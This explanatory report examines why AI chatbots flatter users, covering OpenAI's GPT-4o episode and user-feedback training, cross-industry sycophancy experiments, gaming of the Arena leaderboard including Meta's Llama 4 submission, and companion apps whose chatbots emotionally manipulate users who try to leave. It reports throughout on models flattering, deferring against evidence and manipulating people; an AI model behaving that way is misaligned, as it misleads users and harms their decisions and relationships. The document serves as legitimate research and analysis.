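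The people in the A/B test may have had different tastes from the people who complained online, or the same person may enjoy flattery at first and object to it later. A reporter for Fortune (2025) admitted enjoying ChatGPT's praise for an outline before wondering whether the chatbot would ever point out a second-rate idea. A thumbs-up can record the first reaction and miss the second. OpenAI's published results do not separate these explanations. If people change their minds, asking for feedback at a better time would improve the measure, but if they have lasting differences in taste, some customers will go on rewarding flattery.

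### Complaints in the other direction

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Commercial pressure evidently did not stop the company from shipping a less flattering model. But some users found it cold and said they had lost a friend. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out, but restored it for paying subscribers after users objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). The company had also responded to vocal users in April, when it withdrew a flattering model.

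In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, according to four people with access to OpenAI's Slack. He wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The same month, Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company let customers choose a friendlier personality.

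A company can pursue a target for daily users without flattering them, for example by offering a faster or more capable product. It is also unclear whether GPT-5's manner drove people away. Apptopia's *ChatGPT slowdown; maybe they should have deployed a Vibe Nano Banana?* reported that average use in the United States fell from 28 minutes a day on 30 July to 20.5 minutes by late October. But Apptopia dated the slowdown to mid-September, weeks after GPT-5's release, and pointed to new products from Google and Meta. The memo does show that OpenAI was still setting goals for the kind of measure that had favoured HH six months earlier.

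### "Better use of user signals"

On Monday 1 December, Altman went further and declared a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he wanted a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and was delaying other projects, including advertising and autonomous agents. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, played down the alarm, telling a Fortune conference (2025) that many businesses use such alerts to focus better.

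*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that Altman also told employees in the memo to boost ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback from users, as opposed to professional evaluations of its responses. According to the article, a shift towards such feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, and Altman now believed the company had dealt with the worst effects and could enjoy the benefits. *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* (Tangermann) adds that Altman wanted OpenAI "at the top of things like" LM Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two answers.

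OpenAI could make "better use" of these signals without relying on them more heavily, for instance by discarding ratings that seem to reward flattery. Still, the reason for returning to them was commercial. One person who worked on GPT-4o told Schechner and colleagues that the approach had produced "a 'wow' bump" in daily active users. According to the passages that ziyunli quotes, early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals had shown little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. People were coming back for something that those tests did not measure. It may have been clearer writing or a pleasant tone as well as flattery, and we can't distinguish these from a count of daily users.

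OpenAI continued to face competitive pressure. Fortune (2026) reported that visits to ChatGPT's website fell 5.6% in December while visits to Google's Gemini rose 28%. ChatGPT's traffic partly recovered in January. Website visits exclude app use, so one cannot tell from them whether OpenAI met its 5% goal.

### Training on feedback in 2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. When it announced the decision, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure probably understates the model's appeal, because the company had restored it only for subscribers. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were attached enough to the model to build their own substitutes.

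OpenAI says that feedback from subscribers who liked GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth "directly shaped" the later models GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. A chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic, but training on requests for warmth might also bring back sycophancy. OpenAI's announcement contains no measurements that would show whether it does.

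Yann Dubois, who helps lead the later stages of training at OpenAI, said in a 2026 interview (*OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, thetranscriptdesk) that reinforcement learning had moved beyond maths and coding problems with checkable answers and now aimed at "actual user utility". Utility is closer to what a customer needs than a thumbs-up is, but it is harder to score. OpenAI was also still working on sycophancy in 2026. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes a research lead who listed sycophancy among the areas improved in a new version of GPT-5.5 Instant, four weeks after the first. None of these accounts covers how much weight users' ratings now carry.

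Training can also accidentally reward a habit in which customers have no stake. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had trained a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT with a reward signal that accidentally gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to answers outside that personality, partly because OpenAI reused the model's outputs as training data.

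As with HH, a signal that staff had added for a sensible reason rewarded something they did not want. But the goblins were a quirk, since no competitor had a commercial reason to reward them. OpenAI retired the personality, deleted the signal and filtered the creatures out of its training data, with little reason to fear losing customers. Reducing the influence of user approval is harder, because OpenAI has seen daily use rise with it.

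## Flattery across the industry, and whether users want it

OpenAI's rivals also sell models that flatter. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested eleven models from seven companies and reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Demand from users across the industry could explain this if users do reward flattery, but so could training habits the companies share for other reasons.

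### Eleven models compared with human advisers

Cheng and colleagues studied what they call social sycophancy, approving of a user's actions, views or self-image rather than agreeing with a factual claim. A chatbot can flatter people this way even while contradicting them. For example, if someone writes "I think I did something wrong", it may reply that they did what was right for them.

The researchers used three collections of English text. The first contained 3,027 requests for everyday advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and strangers decide who was at fault. The researchers chose only posts where the strangers had blamed the poster. The third contained 6,560 statements about doing something harmful or dishonest, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. A model's score is the share of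 approvals among its answers that explicitly approve or disapprove of the user's action.

The figure in "49% more often" makes more sense as a difference in percentage points, although the phrase sounds like a ratio. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) listed each model's score in a preprint of the same study.

| | Approval of everyday actions | Approval of harmful or dishonest actions |
|---|---|---|
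| Human advisers | 39% | not measured |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (Anthropic) | 79% | 29% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 80% | 25% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 91% | 67% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 91% | 57% |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 91% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 91% | 57% |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 94% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 94% | 71% |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral) | 77% | 24% |
| Mistral Small 24B (Mistral) | 90% | 40% |
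| Qwen2.5 7B (Alibaba) | 83% | 22% |

On everyday advice, the models approved 87% of the time on average, 48 percentage points more than the human advisers. The published article calls this "48% higher", but the models approved 2.2 times as often as the humans. The headline figure seems to be an average of the figures for the three collections, which are 48, 51 and 47. The 47 is the models' approval rate for harmful or dishonest actions, with no human rate subtracted.

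The size of the gap also depends on the scoring, which excludes answers that take no explicit side. On everyday advice, these made up 57% to 86% of each model's answers. With these included, human advisers approved in 12% of answers and the models in 11% to 40%. Nine models still approved much more often than the humans, but Mistral 7B and Qwen approved about as often. The human answers came from professional columnists and popular Reddit replies, whose writers had no friendship to protect and may have been blunter than most people. The forum result is harder to interpret, because the models sided with the author in 51% of posts and a model that answered at random would have done so half the time.

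Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured flattery without a human baseline. They wrote two opening messages for each of 30 decisions, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, with the user leaning in opposite directions. A balanced adviser would raise much the same points in reply to both. The researchers sent all 60 messages to 54 models from eight companies and had another model count the arguments in the replies. All 54 models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

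Flattery had not increased significantly since 2024. If the small upward trend were real and continued, the models would take about ten years to become as flattering as a version that the researchers had deliberately made more flattering. All the models had the same instruction to have a friendly conversation and keep replies short, so the survey compares the underlying models more than the finished products, which have their own instructions.

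### What differs between developers

Bias towards the user is common across the industry, but its strength varies. The eleven models in Cheng and colleagues' study fall within 17 points of each other on everyday advice, and all score far above humans. On harmful or dishonest actions, their scores range from 22% to 71%. A shared incentive might explain the high scores on everyday advice, but the wide range on harmful actions needs another explanation, such as differences in customers, training or release date.

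Differences in customers explain little of the variation. If selling to businesses gives Anthropic better incentives, as Amodei argues, Claude should flatter less than its rivals. Claude did approve of fewer harmful actions than OpenAI's models, but Google's Gemini, which has a huge consumer audience, approved of fewer still. Two models from the same company, Mistral, were 16 points apart. OpenAI's score for GPT-5 is also uncertain, because only 502 of its 6,421 answers took an explicit side. With seven companies and no record of their training data, this comparison can at most rule out a simple relationship.

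*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), by Tapan Parikh of Cornell Tech, reports a sharper contrast between two products with similar customers. In one test, users of coding agents insisted on something that the project's own documentation contradicted. Anthropic's Claude Code never went along silently in six such exchanges, while OpenAI's Codex did so every time. Both companies sell these products to programmers, so demand alone does not determine how much an agent defers. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash went along silently in three of six exchanges in Google's own coding tool and in all six in another tool called OpenCode. That suggests the software around a model matters too, although six exchanges are very few.

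Release date is a better predictor for some kinds of flattery. Parikh also scripted conversations in which a user insists that 5 × 9 is 54, begs for a backdated doctor's note or wants praise for quitting a job to trade shares. Among 38 models, the oldest third gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) extended the work to 60 models from 13 developers. Models that scored higher on a public capability index tended to give in less often (rank correlation between −0.64 and −0.69).

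How the models responded to the pressure depended more on who built them. Anthropic's models named the user's feelings, warned of consequences and offered an alternative. OpenAI's did less of all three. Google's often referred to their own rules or to being an AI, and Meta's, when they gave in, simply wrote what the user asked for. Each developer's training evidently affects how its models respond, while resistance to pressure has improved across the industry.

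This improvement does not necessarily contradict the flat trend in Conlon and Schwardmann's survey, because the two studies measured different things. A model that is better at arithmetic should be more likely to keep its answer to 5 × 9 when a user disputes it, and one with stricter safety training may refuse to fake a doctor's note. Either model could still offer mostly supportive arguments about a decision with no right answer.

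### A fix for one way of asking

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models on 20 choices between two defensible options, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow, and allowed only yes-or-no answers. Some prompts were neutral ("Is Luna the better choice?"), while others invited agreement ("Luna is the better choice, right?").

Older models tended to agree slightly more when the user added "right?", and newer ones agreed less. In OpenAI's family, the effect went from +4 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to −28 for GPT-6.1 Sol. In Anthropic's, it went from +7 for Claude 3 Haiku to −39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Five of the six model families reversed in this way, all except DeepSeek. Part of the older models' agreement was only a tendency to answer yes, since it shrank when Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with letters. The newer models still agreed less after that change.

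The resistance disappeared when users expressed the same preference differently. "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by 24 points on average compared with the neutral question, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. Replacing "right?" with "maybe?" also raised agreement, by 27 points. The newer models therefore still favoured what the user wanted, but resisted one way of asking for it.

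Parikh warns that if developers trained their models against requests of roughly this form, the models would appear cured on a fixed test but still give way to other requests. OpenAI has trained against sycophancy, using a reward signal described in its GPT-5 documentation, which Parikh cites. Bad publicity over flattery gives every developer a reason to do something similar. If they all focus on the forms of flattery that testers and journalists notice, their models could all improve but still share the same remaining fault.

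The choice of test also affects how developers compare. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tested three small models with twelve alternative pressure scripts and found that their average rate of giving way was 13 to 29 points lower than with the original script. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that a Llama model yielded most to emotional pressure and a GPT model most to claims of authority. Meta could therefore look worse than OpenAI on a test that relies on begging and better on one that relies on credentials.

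### Three experiments with flattering advice

A bias toward flattery across developers' models suggests a shared demand for it only if people prefer flattering answers. Cheng and colleagues tested whether they do in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In two of the experiments, about 1,600 participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own, such as upsetting a sibling by not inviting them to a party, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Both versions of the chatbot were polite, but the researchers had instructed one to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

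After the live chat, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other group. They were also 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where ratings of being in the right were 62% and 43% higher and willingness to repair was 28% and 21% lower. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who had received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

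Participants nevertheless liked the flattering advice more, rating its quality 9% to 15% higher and trusting it more. In the live chat, they were 13% more inclined to use the same chatbot again for similar questions. In the imagined disputes, some participants believed a person had written the reply, and others believed an AI had. Those who believed it came from an AI thought less of the advice, but it influenced them just as much.

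Cheng and colleagues conclude that flattery does harm but also drives engagement, so developers have little incentive to remove it. They doubt that market forces alone will correct the problem, and they call for regulators to require audits before release.

The experiments support a narrower claim about demand, that participants preferred an adviser that always sided with them to one that always disapproved. They included no balanced adviser, so they do not show that people would reject one that weighed both sides. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. The experiments also recorded only what people intended to do, and people who say they will return to a chatbot may not.

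For the same reason, the experiments cannot show how much of the difference in willingness to apologise came from flattery. Some of it may have come from the disapproving chatbot, which could have made people more willing to apologise than they would have been with no advice.

### An experiment with extra flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann included a group that got no AI advice. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions, many of them for real money, on topics like investing, sharing and estimating taxes. Before each decision, participants stated which way they were leaning. They then either decided at once, talked to a normal chatbot for about three minutes, or talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

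The normal chatbot was biased in the participant's favour, with 62% of the arguments it raised supporting the participant's initial leaning. Even so, talking to it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the chats to push people further apart. Participants also made smaller errors after chatting on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to the chatbot still mentioning enough points participants had neglected to outweigh its bias.

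With the extra-flattering chatbot, 77% of the arguments supported the participant's leaning, and the moderating effect almost vanished. Flattery therefore cancelled out most of the benefit of advice, but it did not make participants' choices more extreme than they would have been without advice.

Participants did not want the extra flattery. They rated the more flattering chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it for a later task, though that small difference could plausibly be due to chance. The model mattered more than the flattery, with participants about 5 percentage points more likely to choose GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o. A company competing for these users would gain more from a better model than from a more flattering one.

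Conlon and Schwardmann also found that people who used AI at least weekly were harder to sway, since their choices moderated more than those of less frequent users.

### A preferred middle level

The two studies seem to conflict on whether people want flattery, but they tested different ranges of it. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a disapproving one, and their flattering version endorsed users about as often as commercial models do. Conlon and Schwardmann compared normal chatbots with more flattering ones. If people like a moderate amount of flattery best, that would explain both results.

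For illustration, suppose a flattery scale on which −4 is steady disapproval, 0 is balance, 2 is the flattery of today's chatbots and 4 is extra flattery. Let p be the level people like best, and let a chatbot at level s have an appeal of 50 − (s − p)², which falls as s moves away from p in either direction.

| Level people like best (p) | Disapproving (−4) | Balanced (0) | Normal (2) | Extra flattering (4) |
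|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 50 | 46 | 34 |
| 1 | 25 | 49 | 49 | 41 |
| 2 | 14 | 46 | 50 | 46 |

In every row, people prefer the normal chatbot to the disapproving one, as Cheng and colleagues found, and to the extra-flattering one, as Conlon and Schwardmann found. With this formula, both preferences hold for any p between −1 and 3. But the preference between a normal chatbot and a balanced one varies by row, and neither experiment compared those two.

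The answer determines whether demand can explain the industry's shared bias. If people like today's level best (p = 2), a company would lose some appeal by offering balance or by flattering more. Competition would then keep every developer near the same moderate level of flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann favour this interpretation, suggesting that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point". On this view, demand is a common cause of flattery but also limits it, since no company would gain by flattering much more. The flat trend since 2024 fits this account, as do the complaints that forced OpenAI to withdraw its April 2025 update.

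If people like balance best (p = 0), the whole industry flatters more than its customers want. A developer could then attract users by flattering less, and demand would not explain why so few have. Companies might misread what users want because they rely on quick ratings, or they might share a training method that produces more flattery than they intend.

How much flattery people want probably also depends on the topic. Someone estimating a tax bill gains little from hearing that a wrong figure is right, but someone who has just quarrelled with a sister may badly want support. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants asked for a chat more often for tasks with a correct answer than for moral ones. The two researchers accept that flattery may do more damage when a person's identity or ego is at stake, a situation closer to what Cheng and colleagues studied.

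Even if users' tastes limit how much chatbots flatter them, the flattery that remains may still be harmful. In the live-chat experiment, the flattering chatbot was no more approving than commercial models, yet people who talked to it were less willing to make amends than those who talked to the disapproving one. If developers compete to offer the level of flattery users like best, any harm that level does to users' relationships would remain, because the other person in a quarrel isn't the customer they are trying to please.

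### Flattery without a sales motive

Human ratings can produce flattery even without a sales motive, as Sharma and colleagues argued in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They found sycophancy in five AI assistants, then examined existing data in which people had compared pairs of answers. People were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and the models trained to imitate their judgements sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

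A small bias of this kind can have a large effect after training. Suppose that raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, so that the odds in its favour are 55 to 45, or 1.22. In the standard mathematical description of training on human preferences, the developer limits how far the model may drift from its starting point with a penalty β. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before training, its odds of agreeing after ideal training are

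(0.55 / 0.45)^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, a common setting, the exponent is 10 and the odds rise to 7.4. The model would agree 88% of the time, although the raters only slightly preferred agreement. Real training never reaches this ideal exactly.

This explanation predicts flattery wherever developers train on such judgements, whoever their customers are. Parikh found some evidence for this in four sets of openly published models, including OLMo and Tulu from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The developers had released versions from before and after the later stages of training, so Parikh could see when agreement increased. In all four sets, the later training made the models more likely to side with a user who had already stated a choice. In one OLMo model, the largest jump came from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Stating a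 choice raised agreement by 19 points before this step and by 42 points after it.

A non-profit's model learned to agree in this way, so a developer does not need paying users to produce flattery. Among the four candidate causes of shared faults, the result points to shared data or a shared technique. It does not fully rule out commercial influence, because open developers often use other companies' models to write or judge training examples, and their own models may inherit those models' tendencies.

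Commercial pressure could still affect what a company does about the bias. A developer that knows its raters favour agreement can correct for it, as OpenAI tried to do with its reward signal against sycophancy. Parikh found resistance to "right?" in recent commercial models, but none of the open models developed it at any stage of training. Parikh infers that the leading developers may have added a training step that the open recipes lack, but the data are not enough to identify the step or to tell whether customers had anything to do with it.

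## The public leaderboard decided by users' votes

Most companies collect their users' ratings in private, but one large collection is public. Visitors to Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, then Arena) vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer, and the site's operators turn the votes into a ranking. Companies that tune their models to climb this ranking all have the same target.

### From votes to scores

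*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the voting procedure. A visitor writes a prompt and receives answers from two models, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one answer, declaring a draw or rejecting both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so people cannot judge a model by its reputation.

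A plain count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates competitors' strengths from paired contests even if some of them never meet. If model i has strength πᵢ, then

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The operators find the strengths that best fit all the votes and convert them to a scale like that of chess ratings, on which π is proportional to 10^(score/400). The chance of winning then depends only on the difference d between two scores:

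P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a score of 1,400 should beat one with 1,350 about 57% of the time, since 1/(1 + 10^(−0.125)) = 0.57. A model with a 10-point lead should win only 51% of the time, so voters may barely be able to distinguish models ranked several places apart.

### What a high rank is worth

TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* describes Arena as influencing funding, product launches and publicity. Meta's launch announcement for Llama 4 Maverick, which Willison reproduced, cited an Arena score as evidence that the model performed well for its price. Altman's "code red" memo called for OpenAI to top such rankings.

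First place can change within days. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) noted in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Google's Gemini took it on 14 November 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o on 20 November and another version of Gemini on 21 November. They doubted that one company could top the ranking twice in a week without testing several versions at once. The revenue from first place is hard to estimate, but companies evidently compete for the top spot.

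### The best of 27 versions

Singh and colleagues examined 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard. The researchers found that some developers had tested many unreleased versions under anonymous labels and could choose to publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard and Google tested 10. They found no private tests by academic laboratories.

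Arena replied that any developer could test as many versions as Arena's system had room for, and that it had published this policy in March 2024. It had also helped Cohere test nine unreleased models.

Publishing the best score exaggerates a model's strength even if all the versions are equally good. Each score is based on a limited number of votes, so the measured scores scatter around the true one. If the scatter is normally distributed, the highest of 27 scores is on average 2.0 standard errors too high. With n votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 347/√n points.

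| Votes for each version | Standard error | Average excess of the best of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 22 points |
| 3,000 | 6 points | 13 points |
| 10,000 | 3.5 points | 7 points |

Arena's own estimate is similar, at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues found much larger gains in their simulation. They report about 50 points for 20 versions in their text, but about 100 points for 10 versions in their summary. Arena objected that these figures came from an arbitrary assumption about how widely scores vary.

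Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. But a developer who publishes the higher of two scores benefits from that noise.

The benefit of luck fades as new votes arrive after release, but real differences between versions persist. Suppose the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and each version gets 3,000 votes. The winner's measured score will be about 24 points above the average version's true score. About 7 of those points come from luck and 17 from qualities that voters prefer. The 17 points matter more for misalignment because choosing the winner selects for whatever voters like, including flattery if they like it.

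The operators consider this selection useful, and wrote in a statement quoted by The Decoder that helping models "optimize for millions of people's preferences" is "a positive thing". They are right if votes match what people would endorse on reflection, and private testing is then a form of quality control. But if voters overlook errors in a pleasant answer, private testing favors models whose answers are pleasant but wrong.

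### Training on Arena's questions

Developers also receive data from Arena, since their models must process visitors' prompts to answer them. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Some of these prompts help predict later ones, as 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

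To measure the value of this data, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They tested the copies against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The Cohere model won 23.5% of the comparisons with no Arena data, 42.7% when 30% of its examples came from Arena, and 49.9% when 70% did. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

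Arena objected that an AI judge had picked the winners instead of human voters. This is a serious limitation, because *Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of alignment. A model might therefore score well with the judge without pleasing people. Flat MMLU scores also don't prove that the extra training taught the model only tricks, since it could have become better at answering the kinds of questions that Arena's visitors ask. The experiment does show that a developer with Arena data can make large gains on an Arena-style test without any gain on MMLU.

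### The Llama 4 submission

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version", which was not the version it released. The experimental version took second place on the leaderboard, which confused users who had tried Maverick and thought it worse than lower-ranked models, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

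The operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The operators then tested the released version. It came 32nd, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

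Meta said it had tuned the experimental version for conversation. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. But Meta had not made clear that the score did not apply to the downloadable model. The operators, quoted by Willison (2025), said Meta should have been clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference".

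A gap of 30 places is too large to be due to chance, so the tuning must have made the answers much more appealing to voters. The episode shows that a developer can train a model to win votes and has a reason to do so. It is weaker evidence of harm to users, because Meta did not release the model it tuned for Arena.

### Adjusting the target

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets out the rules as of April 2026. A company that puts a model on the leaderboard shortly before its public release must confirm in writing that the listed and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. If a company has tested a model anonymously, the model's score stays preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. Companies may still test several versions and see the results in private. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to publish every score and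 limit the number of versions, perhaps to three at a time. The new votes remove the benefit of a lucky score, but a company can still gain an advantage by choosing the version that voters like best.

Another correction changes what the ranking rewards. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the statistical model:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·z)

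Here β is a model's strength, z measures the difference in style between the two answers, γ is the effect of that difference on votes, and σ is the function that turns a number into a probability. For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by the sum of their lengths. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (pieces of words) give a z of 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. If longer answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, γ accounts for that advantage, so β no longer includes it.

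Li and colleagues controlled for length, headings, bold text and lists, and found that length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place with a version of GPT-4o.

When Arena later also controlled for emojis and emotional tone, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick dropped and Claude 3.7 rose. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

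These adjustments rely on observed votes, not controlled experiments, so they can also remove credit for real quality. A good answer to a reasoning problem, for example, may be long because it shows its working. The adjustments also cannot correct for a trait that nobody has measured, so a developer that can no longer gain rank from longer answers might still gain it from confident errors.

### Whether the fault reached released models

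The most likely fault is that voters prefer style to accuracy. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, gave people and AI judges deliberately flawed answers, and found that they rated those with factual errors above those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Arena voters are in a similar position, since they can see length and fluency at a glance but have to make an effort to check facts.

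The evidence for agreeableness is less direct. Visitors to Arena favour a positive tone, but a cheerful answer can still tell them that they are wrong. Sharma and colleagues found that people tend to prefer answers that match their views, which is a reason to expect the same of Arena's voters, though Arena's tone analysis did not test for it.

We also know little about how far Arena's votes have shaped the models that people use. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that used its evaluations to improve their models, but it did so in a press release announcing new investment. OpenAI also collected its own ratings from ChatGPT users, which could have encouraged the same habits without any leaderboard. Claude's rise after the style adjustment suggests that companies did not all respond to Arena's raw scores in the same way. The shared incentive to score well may therefore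 have affected all of them, but some much more than others.

The leaderboard is a shared evaluator, one of the alternatives to a shared incentive as a cause of misalignment, but here the two work together. Companies want a high rank for commercial reasons, and Arena's voters determine which model habits lead to one. Closing the site would remove this measure, but companies would still want to please the same kinds of users.

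### Arena in late 2026

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in 2025. Two of the researchers who developed the style adjustment run it, Anastasios Angelopoulos as chief executive and Wei-Lin Chiang as chief technology officer, according to Lightspeed's *Arena*. The academic project already had corporate backing, with Google and Microsoft among the supporters listed in *Chatbot Arena* (2024).

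Arena raised $100 million in May 2025 at a valuation of $600 million, according to PYMNTS' *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* (2025). In October 2026 it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* also reports that its annualized revenue was $100 million in June. Arena earns this money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. It needs a reputation for neutrality to keep selling them, but it also has a reason not to upset the companies it ranks.

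Arena now measures more than votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records the June 2026 launch of Agent Arena, which also scores agents on signals such as whether users download the files they produce or express disapproval. In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which tracks unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims to have finished a task. These measures are closer to what a customer would endorse on reflection than a vote for the nicer answer is.

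New measures can have their own faults. Agent Arena's "steerability" score originally counted how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that was right the first time got no credit. Any developer that trained for the score had the same perverse incentive, and Arena removed it for all of them at once by changing the calculation in September.

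Developers now also consider other tests, including the coding benchmarks used to sell agents. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies, launched a rival leaderboard in September 2025. Its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes much the same method, based on users' votes, with a Bradley-Terry model and adjustments for length and formatting. Developers therefore have much the same target whichever of the two sites they choose.

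Arena is still a common reference point. Between September and October 2026, it added new models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral to its text leaderboard. Visitors can therefore still compare the industry's main products there, but the additions don't show how much weight the developers give to the votes.

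## Companion apps that try to keep users talking

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend, partner or fictional character. They earn money from subscriptions, paid extras and advertising, so their revenue depends heavily on how often and how long people talk. If commercial incentives push rival developers towards the same fault, that fault should be easy to find in these apps. An obvious candidate is a chatbot that makes it hard for users to end a conversation.

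### What happens when users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what happens when a user signs off. In three sets of chatbot conversations, people said goodbye 12% to 23% of the time, and more often in long conversations. The researchers then tested six popular companion apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. It exchanged four messages with a chatbot, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, using 200 replies from each app.

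| App | Manipulative replies | Carries advertising | Sells paid extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

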